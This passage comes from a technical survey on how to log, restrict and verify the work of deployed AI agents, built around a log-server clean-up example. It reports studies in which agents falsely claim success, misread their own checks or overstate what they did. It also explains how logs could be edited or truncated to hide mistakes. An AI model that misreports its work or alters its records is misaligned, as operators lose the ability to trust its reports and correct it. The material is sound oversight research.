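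The flow log is useful mainly for checking the other records. If it shows a 300 GB transfer that nothing in the trace could explain, either the trace is incomplete or another program sent the data. A missing entry is evidence that no transfer took place only if the flow log covers that part of the network and records all traffic rather than a sample. Traffic between two programs on the same machine may never appear in it.

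Joining records from several machines by time also requires synchronized clocks. If the database server's clock is two minutes fast, its log may show the agent logging in after the transfer began. An engineer who finds the same connection identifier or file name in both records can join them without relying on the time.

### Protecting records from changes

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit a log afterwards. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. AgentTrace writes append-only files, but only its own code follows that rule, so another program with access to the disk could still change old entries. A storage service on a separate machine can enforce the rule against the agent, provided the agent's credentials don't allow it to switch the rule off.

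Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows how to find two texts that share one. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is enough to see how it works. Let each entry be a number, let h₀ = 0, and let H be the last three digits of 3 × (previous fingerprint) + (entry). Three entries from the log server might give:

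| Entry | Value | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GB in use at the start | 950 | 3 × 0 + 950 = 950 | 950 |
| 2. GB deleted | 300 | 3 × 950 + 300 = 3,150 | 150 |
| 3. GB in use at the end | 650 | 3 × 150 + 650 = 1,100 | 100 |

Now someone changes the second entry from 300 to 40. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 890 for the second fingerprint and 320 for the third, and neither matches its stored value. The toy function is easy to cheat, because an entry of 1,300 would give the same fingerprint as 300, but SHA-256 has no known shortcut like this.

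The chain alone does not stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole file, since the attacker can recalculate all the fingerprints. It also doesn't reveal that someone cut off the last entries, because a shorter chain is still consistent. Both attacks can be detected if the recorder regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a place the attacker can't reach. If an auditor's server holds the value 100 for entry 3, a rewritten chain that ends in 320 does not match, and neither does a chain that stops at entry 2. Entries made after the last fingerprint was sent are still exposed to both attacks.

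A digital signature can also identify the recorder. The recorder signs each entry or fingerprint with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If the agent can read the file that contains the key, the agent might have signed the text instead of the recorder.

These measures protect a record only once it exists. Suppose a faulty clean-up tool deletes 300 GB and returns "40 GB deleted". The harness logs the reply, the recorder chains and signs it, and every check passes. The record is authentic but contains a false statement. An authentic record can also be incomplete, if the recorder was off for ten minutes or the harness never logged a certain kind of call. Numbering the events helps reveal gaps, since a jump from 17 to 19 suggests a lost event. The Claude events that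 Niemi describes carry sequence numbers.

Even an honest record keeper may change old records for good reasons. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic removed the names of files and documents from the activity feed it offers to business customers, including from activities already recorded. Customers with a key that has additional rights can still look up the names by identifier. A company that needs the original records should export its own copy as they are created.

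### Missing standards and legal duties

The techniques in this section exist, but organisations have little guidance on which to use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4, collects views on this from three workshops and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. The report documents what practitioners find difficult, but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

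Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, service stability, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. One challenge they list is logging across distributed infrastructure, a larger version of the database server problem above. Participants complained of a lack of standards to monitor against, and one said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Agents do not yet have standardised identifiers, which makes unexpected activity harder to trace to a particular agent. The companies that develop, host and use a system may each hold only part of its records.

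The report's quotations and papers covered service stability and compliance less than the other categories. Practitioners may consider these topics settled, or they may have neglected them. Neglect would be worrying for agents that act on production systems, because much of the evidence in this section belongs to those two categories.

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after the sale, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and users to keep the logs they control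 for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

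An agent that tidies a log server would probably fall outside the high-risk class, unless it served as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. It doesn't require hash chains or records from outside the system. A provider could therefore meet the logging requirement with an inside trace that has most of the gaps described above.

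### How much to keep

A complete record is expensive, partly because agents send the same text again and again. OpenTelemetry defines the input field of a model call as the chat history that the model received, and in most agents the history grows with every call. If a run makes n calls and each adds k tokens, the spans together hold

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 50 calls and 2,000 tokens per call, that is 2.55 million tokens, although the run contains only 100,000 tokens of different text. Storing each message once, and letting the spans refer to it, cuts the volume by a factor of about 25 without losing anything. An operator should try this before resorting to sampling.

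Privacy is harder to reconcile with completeness. The prompts of an agent that answers customers contain the customers' messages, and the output of a shell command may contain passwords. A probe like AgentSight's copies traffic in readable form, which can include the key that the agent uses to pay for its model. Anthropic advises customers to leave the content options off unless they have approved their monitoring system to store such data. Removing names may not protect users, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that an outsider could identify an agent's user from the times and details of its activity.

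One answer is to control who holds the full record. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes how business customers can send the complete record of Claude's work in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, including prompts and tool outputs, to their own server. The customers then decide on encryption and how long to keep the record.

Operators can also record more detail for riskier calls. For the log-server agent, the duration and status of every call are easy to record and reveal little. The full text of a command matters when the call changes or deletes something. When a call only reads a log, operators can often omit the output, which may be large and full of customer data. But if the agent acted on what it read in that log, an engineer won't be able to see it later.

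An operator can delete personal data on schedule without breaking a hash chain. If the recorder keeps the text in a separate store and puts only its hash in the chain, the chain can still be verified after the text is deleted. Anyone could still identify a short text, such as a name, by hashing a million likely names and looking for a match. To prevent this, the recorder should add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

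## Limiting what the agent may do

Cruz (2026) notes in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that logging a failure doesn't repair it. An operator who wants to prevent an agent from deleting last month's logs therefore has to restrict the agent before it acts.

Some restrictions work without the operator having to predict the agent's behaviour or interpret its reasoning. When an agent asks a server to delete a file, the server checks whether the agent's account has permission to delete it and refuses if it doesn't. This prevents harm only if the check works and the denied permission covers the harm in question. An account that can't delete a log but can write to it could still empty it.

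Operators can limit an agent with narrow credentials, a fixed list of tools, isolation from outside networks, rules checked before each call, human approval or reversible transactions. These are listed roughly from the firmest limits, which add the least overhead, to the most flexible, which add the most. A narrow credential adds almost no overhead per call but applies the same limits in all circumstances. A human approver can consider the circumstances but may need minutes or hours. A reversible transaction lets operators undo a harmful change after it happens.

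### Credentials, tools and networks

The log-server agent has to delete some files, so an account with no delete rights couldn't do the job. On Linux, the right to delete a file normally depends on the folder that holds it, and ordinary permissions can't be limited to files older than 90 days. One solution is a small fixed program that moves each log to a folder called `expired` once it is more than 90 days old. The agent's account gets write access to that folder and nowhere else. The 90-day policy then depends on a few lines of code, which are much easier to test than a language model.

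Larger systems can divide rights among several components. *AOI* (2026) describes a cloud repair system in which the component that observes can't run commands, the one that probes the system can't change it, and the one that makes changes may use only commands on a strict list. A mistaken diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair, but only through a command on the list.

If an agent's tool list includes `run_shell`, the agent can start any program that its account may run, however narrow its other tools are. Three narrower tools would be enough for this task: one to list logs, one to read the free space and one to delete a single log. But they take time to build, and with only those tools the agent couldn't fix the problem if something else had filled the disk, such as a crashed program's memory dump.

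Isolation restricts the connections a machine can make, whichever tool or program tries to make them. Blocking the log server's connections to other hosts would have prevented the 300 GB transfer to the database server. But most agents must reach their model and a few services, so isolation in practice means a list of allowed destinations. If the list allows too much, the mistake can go unnoticed because the agent's ordinary work still succeeds, as some agent incidents in 2026 showed. The operator should therefore test from inside the environment, before a run, that forbidden connections fail.

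### Checking a rule before each call

Permissions can't express every policy. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that a program checks while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a call to a particular tool, a change in the environment or the end of the run. The check is a set of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement can stop the run, ask the user, send the problem back to the model for a new plan or carry out a fixed action.

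Suppose the log-server agent has a tool called `delete_log`. A rule in the style of AgentSpec could be:

```
rule @keep_recent_logs
trigger delete_log
check
  younger_than(90)
enforce
  stop
end
```

It would work as follows:

1. The model requests `delete_log` for an 80 GB file that is 30 days old.
2. Before running the call, the harness compares it with the rules. The tool's name matches the trigger.
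3. The predicate `younger_than(90)`, a short function that the operator wrote, reads the file's date from the server and returns "true".
4. The harness ends the run instead of calling the tool, and the file stays.

If the enforcement were `llm_self_examine`, the model would receive a notice of the violation and could choose an older file instead. The rule would be much harder to write for `run_shell`, because the predicate would have to determine which files a command would delete.

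Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including a programming agent that they gave 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. According to the paper's category counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 did not contain the fault the instruction asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Wang and colleagues read the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

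The second test used a household robot agent and 250 hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third test, a self-driving system complied with traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the programming agent's runs took 25.4 seconds.

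However, the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that AgentSpec can stop dangers that someone has already described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Others were too broad. When told to prevent harmful pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

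### Checking a tool's result

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) add a check after the tool call. They give each tool t a contract, written {P} t {Q}, where P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. ToolGate keeps a store of trusted facts, S, and makes a tool available only if S satisfies P. After the tool returns a result r, ToolGate tests Q against S and r. If Q holds, ToolGate adds r to S and to the model's context. Otherwise, it discards r and leaves S unchanged.

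For `delete_log`, the precondition P might require S to contain the file's path and a date more than 90 days ago, and the postcondition Q might require the reply to name the same file. If the tool deletes a different file and reports its name, Q fails and the model never uses the reply. This protects the agent's information but not the server, because the file is still gone. P is also limited because it tests stored facts, which may be out of date by the time of the call. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static.

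They evaluated ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks of tool use. The table gives GPT-5.2's average success rate on MCP-Universe, whose tasks involve tools from real services:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |

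ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls on this benchmark, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. Common reasons were invented values and empty replies. The experiment suggests that limits can make an agent more useful by catching its mistakes early. It doesn't measure how much harm the limits prevented, because rejecting an empty search result counts the same as rejecting a dangerous deletion.

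### Harmless calls that add up to a failure

A rule can judge every call correctly and still let the run fail. Suppose the log server holds 200 GB of logs older than 90 days, so deleting them would leave 25% of the disk free. The agent may copy files on the server and delete expired logs. To be careful, it backs up each batch before deleting it, but the backup folder is on the same disk:

| Call | Allowed because | Disk in use afterwards |
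|---|---|---|
| Copy 40 GB of expired logs to the backup folder | It deletes nothing | 990 GB |
| Delete the 40 GB of originals | They are older than 90 days | 950 GB |
| Repeat both steps four times | The same reasons apply | 950 GB |

After ten harmless steps, the disk is as full as before, and a rule on single deletions can't detect this. AgentSpec also allows rules that examine earlier steps or run when the agent finishes, so the operator could add a final check of free space.

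An agent needs limits on totals as well as on individual actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated small payments that a policy allowed individually but that together defeated its purpose. Limiting the total over a period of time prevented this in every trial.

### Human approval

People can handle cases that the rules don't cover, but only if few enough requests reach them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending the remaining requests to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a scientific computing platform. Its agents can read freely and can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's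 own permissions.

A reviewer who gets too many requests may stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards for the same agent, one that sends five approval requests a day and another that sends five hundred. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31, the prompts contained too little information for an informed decision. Some reports involved both.

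A log of approvals doesn't record how carefully anyone considered them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. So it would be risky for a tool to stop asking for approval just because someone has approved a hundred requests.

Approval prompts would be more helpful if they described an action's effect. A reviewer asked to approve `find /var/log -size +1G -delete` has to work out what the command would delete. The prompt could instead say "Delete 14 logs, 300 GB in total, the newest 3 days old, no backup", though the harness would first have to find the matching files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action is recoverable.

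Another option is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan, and others that ask only when an action would reach outside an isolated environment. Approving a plan takes one decision, but the situation may change before the agent carries it out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the same problem with permissions set in advance.

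In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task and no wrongly blocked actions. But the approvers were programs, so the test can't show whether people would stay attentive.

### Undoing changes that make things worse

Reversible transactions let an agent try a change and keep it only if the result is acceptable. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply this idea to a group of agents that repair cloud systems. They measure the severity of a system's state s as

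μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair attempt works as follows:

1. The system gives one agent exclusive permission to make changes and records the current state.
2. The agent runs up to 20 commands. The software puts each change on a stack, together with the state it replaced.
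3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

No attempt can end with a higher severity than it started with, so no series of attempts can either. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers would still experience the worse state until the undo finished.

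The proof assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore blocks commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult, especially when a change involves outside systems.

The guarantee also covers only what μ measures. Removing last month's logs could clear a "disk full" alert and lower the severity, so STRATUS would keep the change. The backup would still exist, but the severity score would not reflect the need to restore it.

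With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark and 9 of 18 on ITBench. The best competing agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing a failed attempt | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
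| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

Retrying helped little unless the agent started again from a clean state. The sample is small, and both benchmarks use emulated cloud systems. In eight ITBench problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting components, which cleared the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues note that this may not work for persistent faults, such as a wrong configuration.

Undoing an agent's changes is harder when one task affects several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits files, inserts database records and calls a web service. It proposes attaching one identifier to all the changes, restoring saved versions where they exist, and compensating for the other changes, for example by refunding a payment. If several agents work at once, undoing one agent's changes must not remove another's.

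The agent also has to know whether a change took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested what happens when a server carries out a request but its reply gets lost. Two small open models completed 83.54% of normal runs. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.72% of the runs whose normal counterpart had succeeded. Simply retrying repeated the action, such as charging a customer, in 53.33% of trials. Servers that recognised a repeated request by its identifier prevented duplicates, but only 3 of the 12 tasks had such servers.

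### Gaps, delays and blocked work

Rules can miss whole classes of action. *Nidus* (2026) tested a system that checks changes to an engineering project against formal rules. The test removed 49 elements one at a time, and the system blocked 32 of the removals. It blocked none of the five connector removals, because no rule covered them until the developers added one. It also allowed the removal of ten of its own rules, because the test copy lacked a setting that the production version uses.

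When someone gives an agent a new tool, the existing rules may not cover it. The rule for `delete_log` won't run if the agent calls a new tool named `archive_log`, even if that tool removes the original file. If the harness refuses every tool without a rule, the call fails, which exposes the missing rule before the tool can cause damage. Someone then has to write a rule before the agent can use the tool.

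This strictness slows the agent and blocks some useful work. Software can check a rule in milliseconds, but nobody may be awake at 01:10 to approve a deletion before the 02:00 deadline. Developers may switch off limits that block too much, as Mondl and colleagues warned about overly narrow rules. Operators can estimate a limit's effect on speed and useful work by running the same ordinary tasks with and without it, as Wang and colleagues did with the robot's safe tasks.

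Tests like these are especially useful because there is little evidence from real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence for practices such as rollback came mainly from code repositories and test environments. For agent applications, it found only one study with evidence from production.

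## Checking whether the task was really done

An agent can stay within its limits and still fail at its task. The operator usually learns the outcome from the agent's self-report, its statement of what it did and whether it finished. If that statement is wrong, the next person or program may rely on work that was never done.

### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents against the record of the work before each report. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or doesn't fully support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. The reports contained almost six checkable claims on average, so a report can have an unfaithful claim and still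 be mostly accurate. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and the rate inside companies may differ.

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also examined claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
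| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and promised the user all results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent wrote that a tool prints no final message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run with that message |
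| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. An agent can make an unfaithful claim about work it actually did. In the first example, the agent raised the limit, but the change had no effect on the page the user was looking at.

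Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which gives a language model the report, the record of the run and a set of checks drawn from the four categories. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93%, compared with 80% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

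FaithDetector uses only the record of the run, so it can't settle a claim that the record leaves open. The 339 classified claims came from a set of 395. For the other 56 (14%), the records did not establish the state of the work, even though the agent had already admitted a problem. The detector's score also excludes claims that the annotators couldn't settle.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a narrower problem he calls false success, in which an agent reports that it completed a task but the state of the system shows that it didn't. He used data from two benchmarks. The first simulates customer service and compares the final state with the required one. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those ended with the agent claiming success, for example by reporting a refund that wasn't in the database. On the second benchmark, some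 agents record "success" or "fail" when they finish. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. Those agents used older models such as GPT-4o, so this rate may not apply to current ones.

In the customer-service runs, false success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks independent checking may explain the difference, but wants tests in more settings of this kind before calling it the cause.

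He also asked five language models to read customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had finished. His measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that weighs words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, which makes it useful for choosing which runs to check first. But it learned which phrases tend to accompany failure on one benchmark, and it doesn't read the database either.

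### A contract for one task

Reading the system's state directly is a more reliable check. Orzechowski and colleagues tested how much this helps on Onedata, a live service that joins storage sites run by independent organisations. Onedata is eventually consistent, so a change takes time to reach every site, and the sites may hold different data until then. An "ok" from Onedata therefore means only that it has accepted a request.

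Before each run, the researchers fixed what they call a completion contract. Companies often sign service-level agreements, in which a provider promises, for instance, that its service will be available 99.9% of the time. A completion contract puts the obligation on the agent, the service's customer, and covers a single task. For the task "replicate this file to site B, and confirm it arrived", it contained:

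- **A predicate:** the number of bytes at site B equals the size of the original file.
- **A start and a deadline:** the agent has 30 seconds, counted from just before it begins.
- **An obligated party:** the agent.
- **A recovery policy:** what the system does if the file isn't there in time.

A program called the verifier reads the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. It has read-only access and runs outside the agent's session, so the agent's interpretation can't affect the verdict. The three possible verdicts are the same as for the log server, and the verdict is "met" if at least one reading satisfies the predicate by the deadline. If the file arrives after 31 seconds, the verdict remains "not met", but the verifier can record the late arrival.

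The second task was to delete a file from every site. Its predicate required that the file's path be gone and that no site hold any of the file's data. Seven models from five families, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted each task eight times, for 56 runs per condition. The agents could also use their tools to inspect the state.

### Five ways of deciding that a task is done

Orzechowski and colleagues recorded the runs without interfering and then applied five rules to the same records:

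1. **Self-report:** accept the run if the agent reports that it has finished.
2. **Calls and health:** accept it unless a call failed or the service raised a health alarm.
3. **Transcript judge:** let another model, here Claude Sonnet 5, read the agent's calls and final answer, but not the state of the service.
4. **One state reading:** read the state once, when the agent reports.
5. **State until the deadline:** apply the contract.

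In the ordinary placement runs, 33 of the 56 files reached site B in time and 23 did not. In another 56 runs, the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so every placement missed the deadline. Of the 56 deletions, 40 succeeded and 16 failed. The table counts false passes (failures that a rule accepted) and false alarms (successes that it didn't accept):

| Rule | False passes, placement (of 23) | False alarms, placement (of 33) | False passes, delayed placement (of 56) | False passes, deletion (of 16) |
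|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One state reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| State until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the researchers used this rule's verdicts as the standard for the other four. The experiment measures how far those four rules depart from the contract. It doesn't measure how often the contract itself is wrong.

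In the 56 ordinary placement runs, the agents reported success 45 times and were right 24 times. They also correctly didn't report success in two runs that failed, so the agents' reports were correct for 26 runs. An operator who ignored the reports and accepted every run as successful would have been right 33 times.

The nine false alarms came from agents that placed the file in time but never reported it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error separately in agents that act in simulated houses. Its benchmark, VIGIL, gives one score for reaching the required state and another for both reaching it and reporting it correctly. Two models each reached the required state in about 40% of runs, but when a correct report was also required, one scored 37.1% and the other 17.4%. The combined score alone would make the second model look much worse at the physical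 task than it was.

The calls-and-health rule missed 14 placement failures because there is no error when the agent never makes a request, or when the service accepts a request for the wrong target. The rule did even worse with the delayed transfer because every component stayed healthy while the file was late.

Unlike Advani's judges, which were too trusting, the transcript judge was too cautious. It accepted 13 ordinary placements, all of them real, but failed to accept 20 others, four of them because the software couldn't interpret its answer. It accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, and its verdict was "undetermined" for 44 of the 56 deletion runs. Those verdicts may reflect real uncertainty, but they leave the operator with almost as much to check as before.

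One state reading agreed with the contract in 55 of the 56 ordinary placements. In all 33 successful placements, the file was already at site B when the reading was taken.

### Why agents' own checks fail

Orzechowski and colleagues found that in 20 of the 21 runs where an agent falsely reported a placement, the agent had made at least one check first. Six agents read the target, found nothing there and reported success anyway. Five took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived. Four read the total size of the parent folder instead of the size of the file. In the other five runs, the file did arrive, but only after the deadline. The agents' instructions hadn't mentioned the deadline, so those five reports broke the contract but were otherwise correct.

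A similar pattern appears on much harder tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how the model Kimi K3, in a harness called openJiuwen, handled 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. The agent failed 45, and 35 of the failed runs ended with a final report. In all 35, the agent said it had verified every requirement. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same claim, it would have been true in only 34% of the reports that contained it.

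These agents had to invent their own tests, because the harness didn't give them the benchmark's criteria. One task was to design the chip of a small games console so that its video output matched reference images exactly. The agent didn't have the images, so it built its own model of the console for comparison. Real repairs reduced the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. The agent then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design, found no difference and reported pixel-perfect output without fixing the remaining defect. The benchmark's grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. With a different harness, the same AI model removed the defect and passed.

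Reminding an agent to check again may not help. openJiuwen prompted the agent to do a full recheck in 54 of the 63 tasks, but the reminder didn't determine the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read closely. In the console run, the agent spent seven more turns on the recheck and used the same faulty comparison.

Coding agents can also test the wrong part of a program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes agents that checked a convenient component instead of the behaviour the user had asked for. For example, an agent might test a new function for shipping costs while the checkout page still calls the old one. On tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of failures came from components that handled the same data inconsistently, which testing one component alone wouldn't reveal.

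Sometimes the agent has good evidence and misjudges it. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on robot tasks, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. The researchers gave a fresh model only the final images the agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The fresh model may have done well here because these images, unlike a transcript, show at least part of the final state. Telling the agent which individual actions had failed helped much less, reducing the share of failed runs with a completion claim from 87.5% to 81.2%.

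Orzechowski and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they know the contract. On the same day, they ran 56 placements with the original instructions and 56 with the exact target, the predicate, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout:

| Result (of 56 runs) | Original instructions | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
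| No transfer requested | 11 | 5 |
| Contract not met | 23 | 8 |
| Contract not met, but reported complete | 23 | 6 |

The contract made the agents much better at the task, so they failed less often and made fewer false reports of success. But when an agent did fail, it still usually claimed to have succeeded. Operators therefore have good reason to give the agent its acceptance conditions, as long as a separate program checks whether they are met.

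A check can also change the state it is meant to verify. An agent that tests an order form by submitting an order leaves a fake order in the database. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running such checks on a copy where possible and rereading the real state afterwards.

### When to read the state

A single state reading wrongly passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions and 1 of the 23 failed placements. One satisfying reading before the deadline is enough for a task to count as "met", so a full reading in that time should almost never pass a failed deletion. Orzechowski and colleagues don't break down the nine cases, but this suggests that the readings either came after the deadline or covered only part of the predicate.

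The following invented deletion illustrates both problems:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agent requests the deletion, and the service returns "ok" |
| 5 | The file's path disappears, but both sites still hold its data |
| 14 | Site A removes its data |
| 30 | The deadline passes, and site B still holds its data |
| 36 | Site B removes its data |
| 40 | The agent reports that the file is gone |

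The correct verdict is "not met". A check that looks only for the path would pass the deletion from second 5 onwards. A full reading at second 40 would also pass it, because by then nothing is left to show that site B still had the data at second 30. A full reading at second 10 would show data at both sites, but it would show the same if site B were about to finish on time. Only repeated, timestamped readings up to the deadline can show whether site B finished on time.

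Whether six seconds matter depends on why the operator set the deadline. In the placement runs, no file arrived within 10 seconds, 15 arrived within 20, 33 within 30 and 36 within 40. The success rate for the same agents and service would have ranged from 0% to 64%, depending on which of these deadlines the operator chose. An operator should base the deadline on why the task is needed, then check that the service is normally fast enough to meet it.

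The opposite problem arises when a condition is true when the agent checks it but false soon afterwards. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a database fault that an outside process restored about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test write to the database succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly. The false reports therefore came from a single well-timed success in each run, not from agents hiding a fault they had seen persist.

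The contract's rule would have the same weakness if one of its readings fell in the good second. The predicate for a repair should therefore require the condition to hold for some time, for example "fewer than 1% of requests fail at every reading for three minutes".

The main benchmark in *Incident-Arena* applies this idea to 20 repair tasks on live applications. After the agent stops, the verifier measures speed and error rates for 180 seconds while traffic continues. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. Fu and colleagues confirmed that, for every task, a known repair passes and doing nothing fails.

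The 3,000 trials used ten combinations of model and harness. In 782 failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal range. Some runs belong to both groups. In many of the runs where the agent had made every correct change, it stopped too early, for example while a backlog of requests was still draining.

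Runs in which the agent checked its work more did not pass more often. Among runs in which the agent made all the correct changes, 63% passed when it ran fewer than five checks afterward, compared with 52% when it ran nine or more. Harder cases may have prompted more checks, but agents also broke working repairs by continuing to make changes.

### Holding back the report until the check passes

In another set of runs, Orzechowski and colleagues used the contract as a gate, so that the system released the agent's report only after the verdict was "met". If the verdict was "not met", the recovery policy worked as follows:

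1. The system examines the agent's calls and the state readings to decide whether the agent or the service fell short.
2. If the agent never made a valid request in time, the system starts it again with the correct target identifier.
3. If the request was valid and on time but the data was late, the system waits and reads the state again.
4. If both fell short, it restarts the agent and then waits. If the evidence is unclear, it escalates the case and checks once more.
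5. After three rounds or 120 seconds, the task ends as "unverified".

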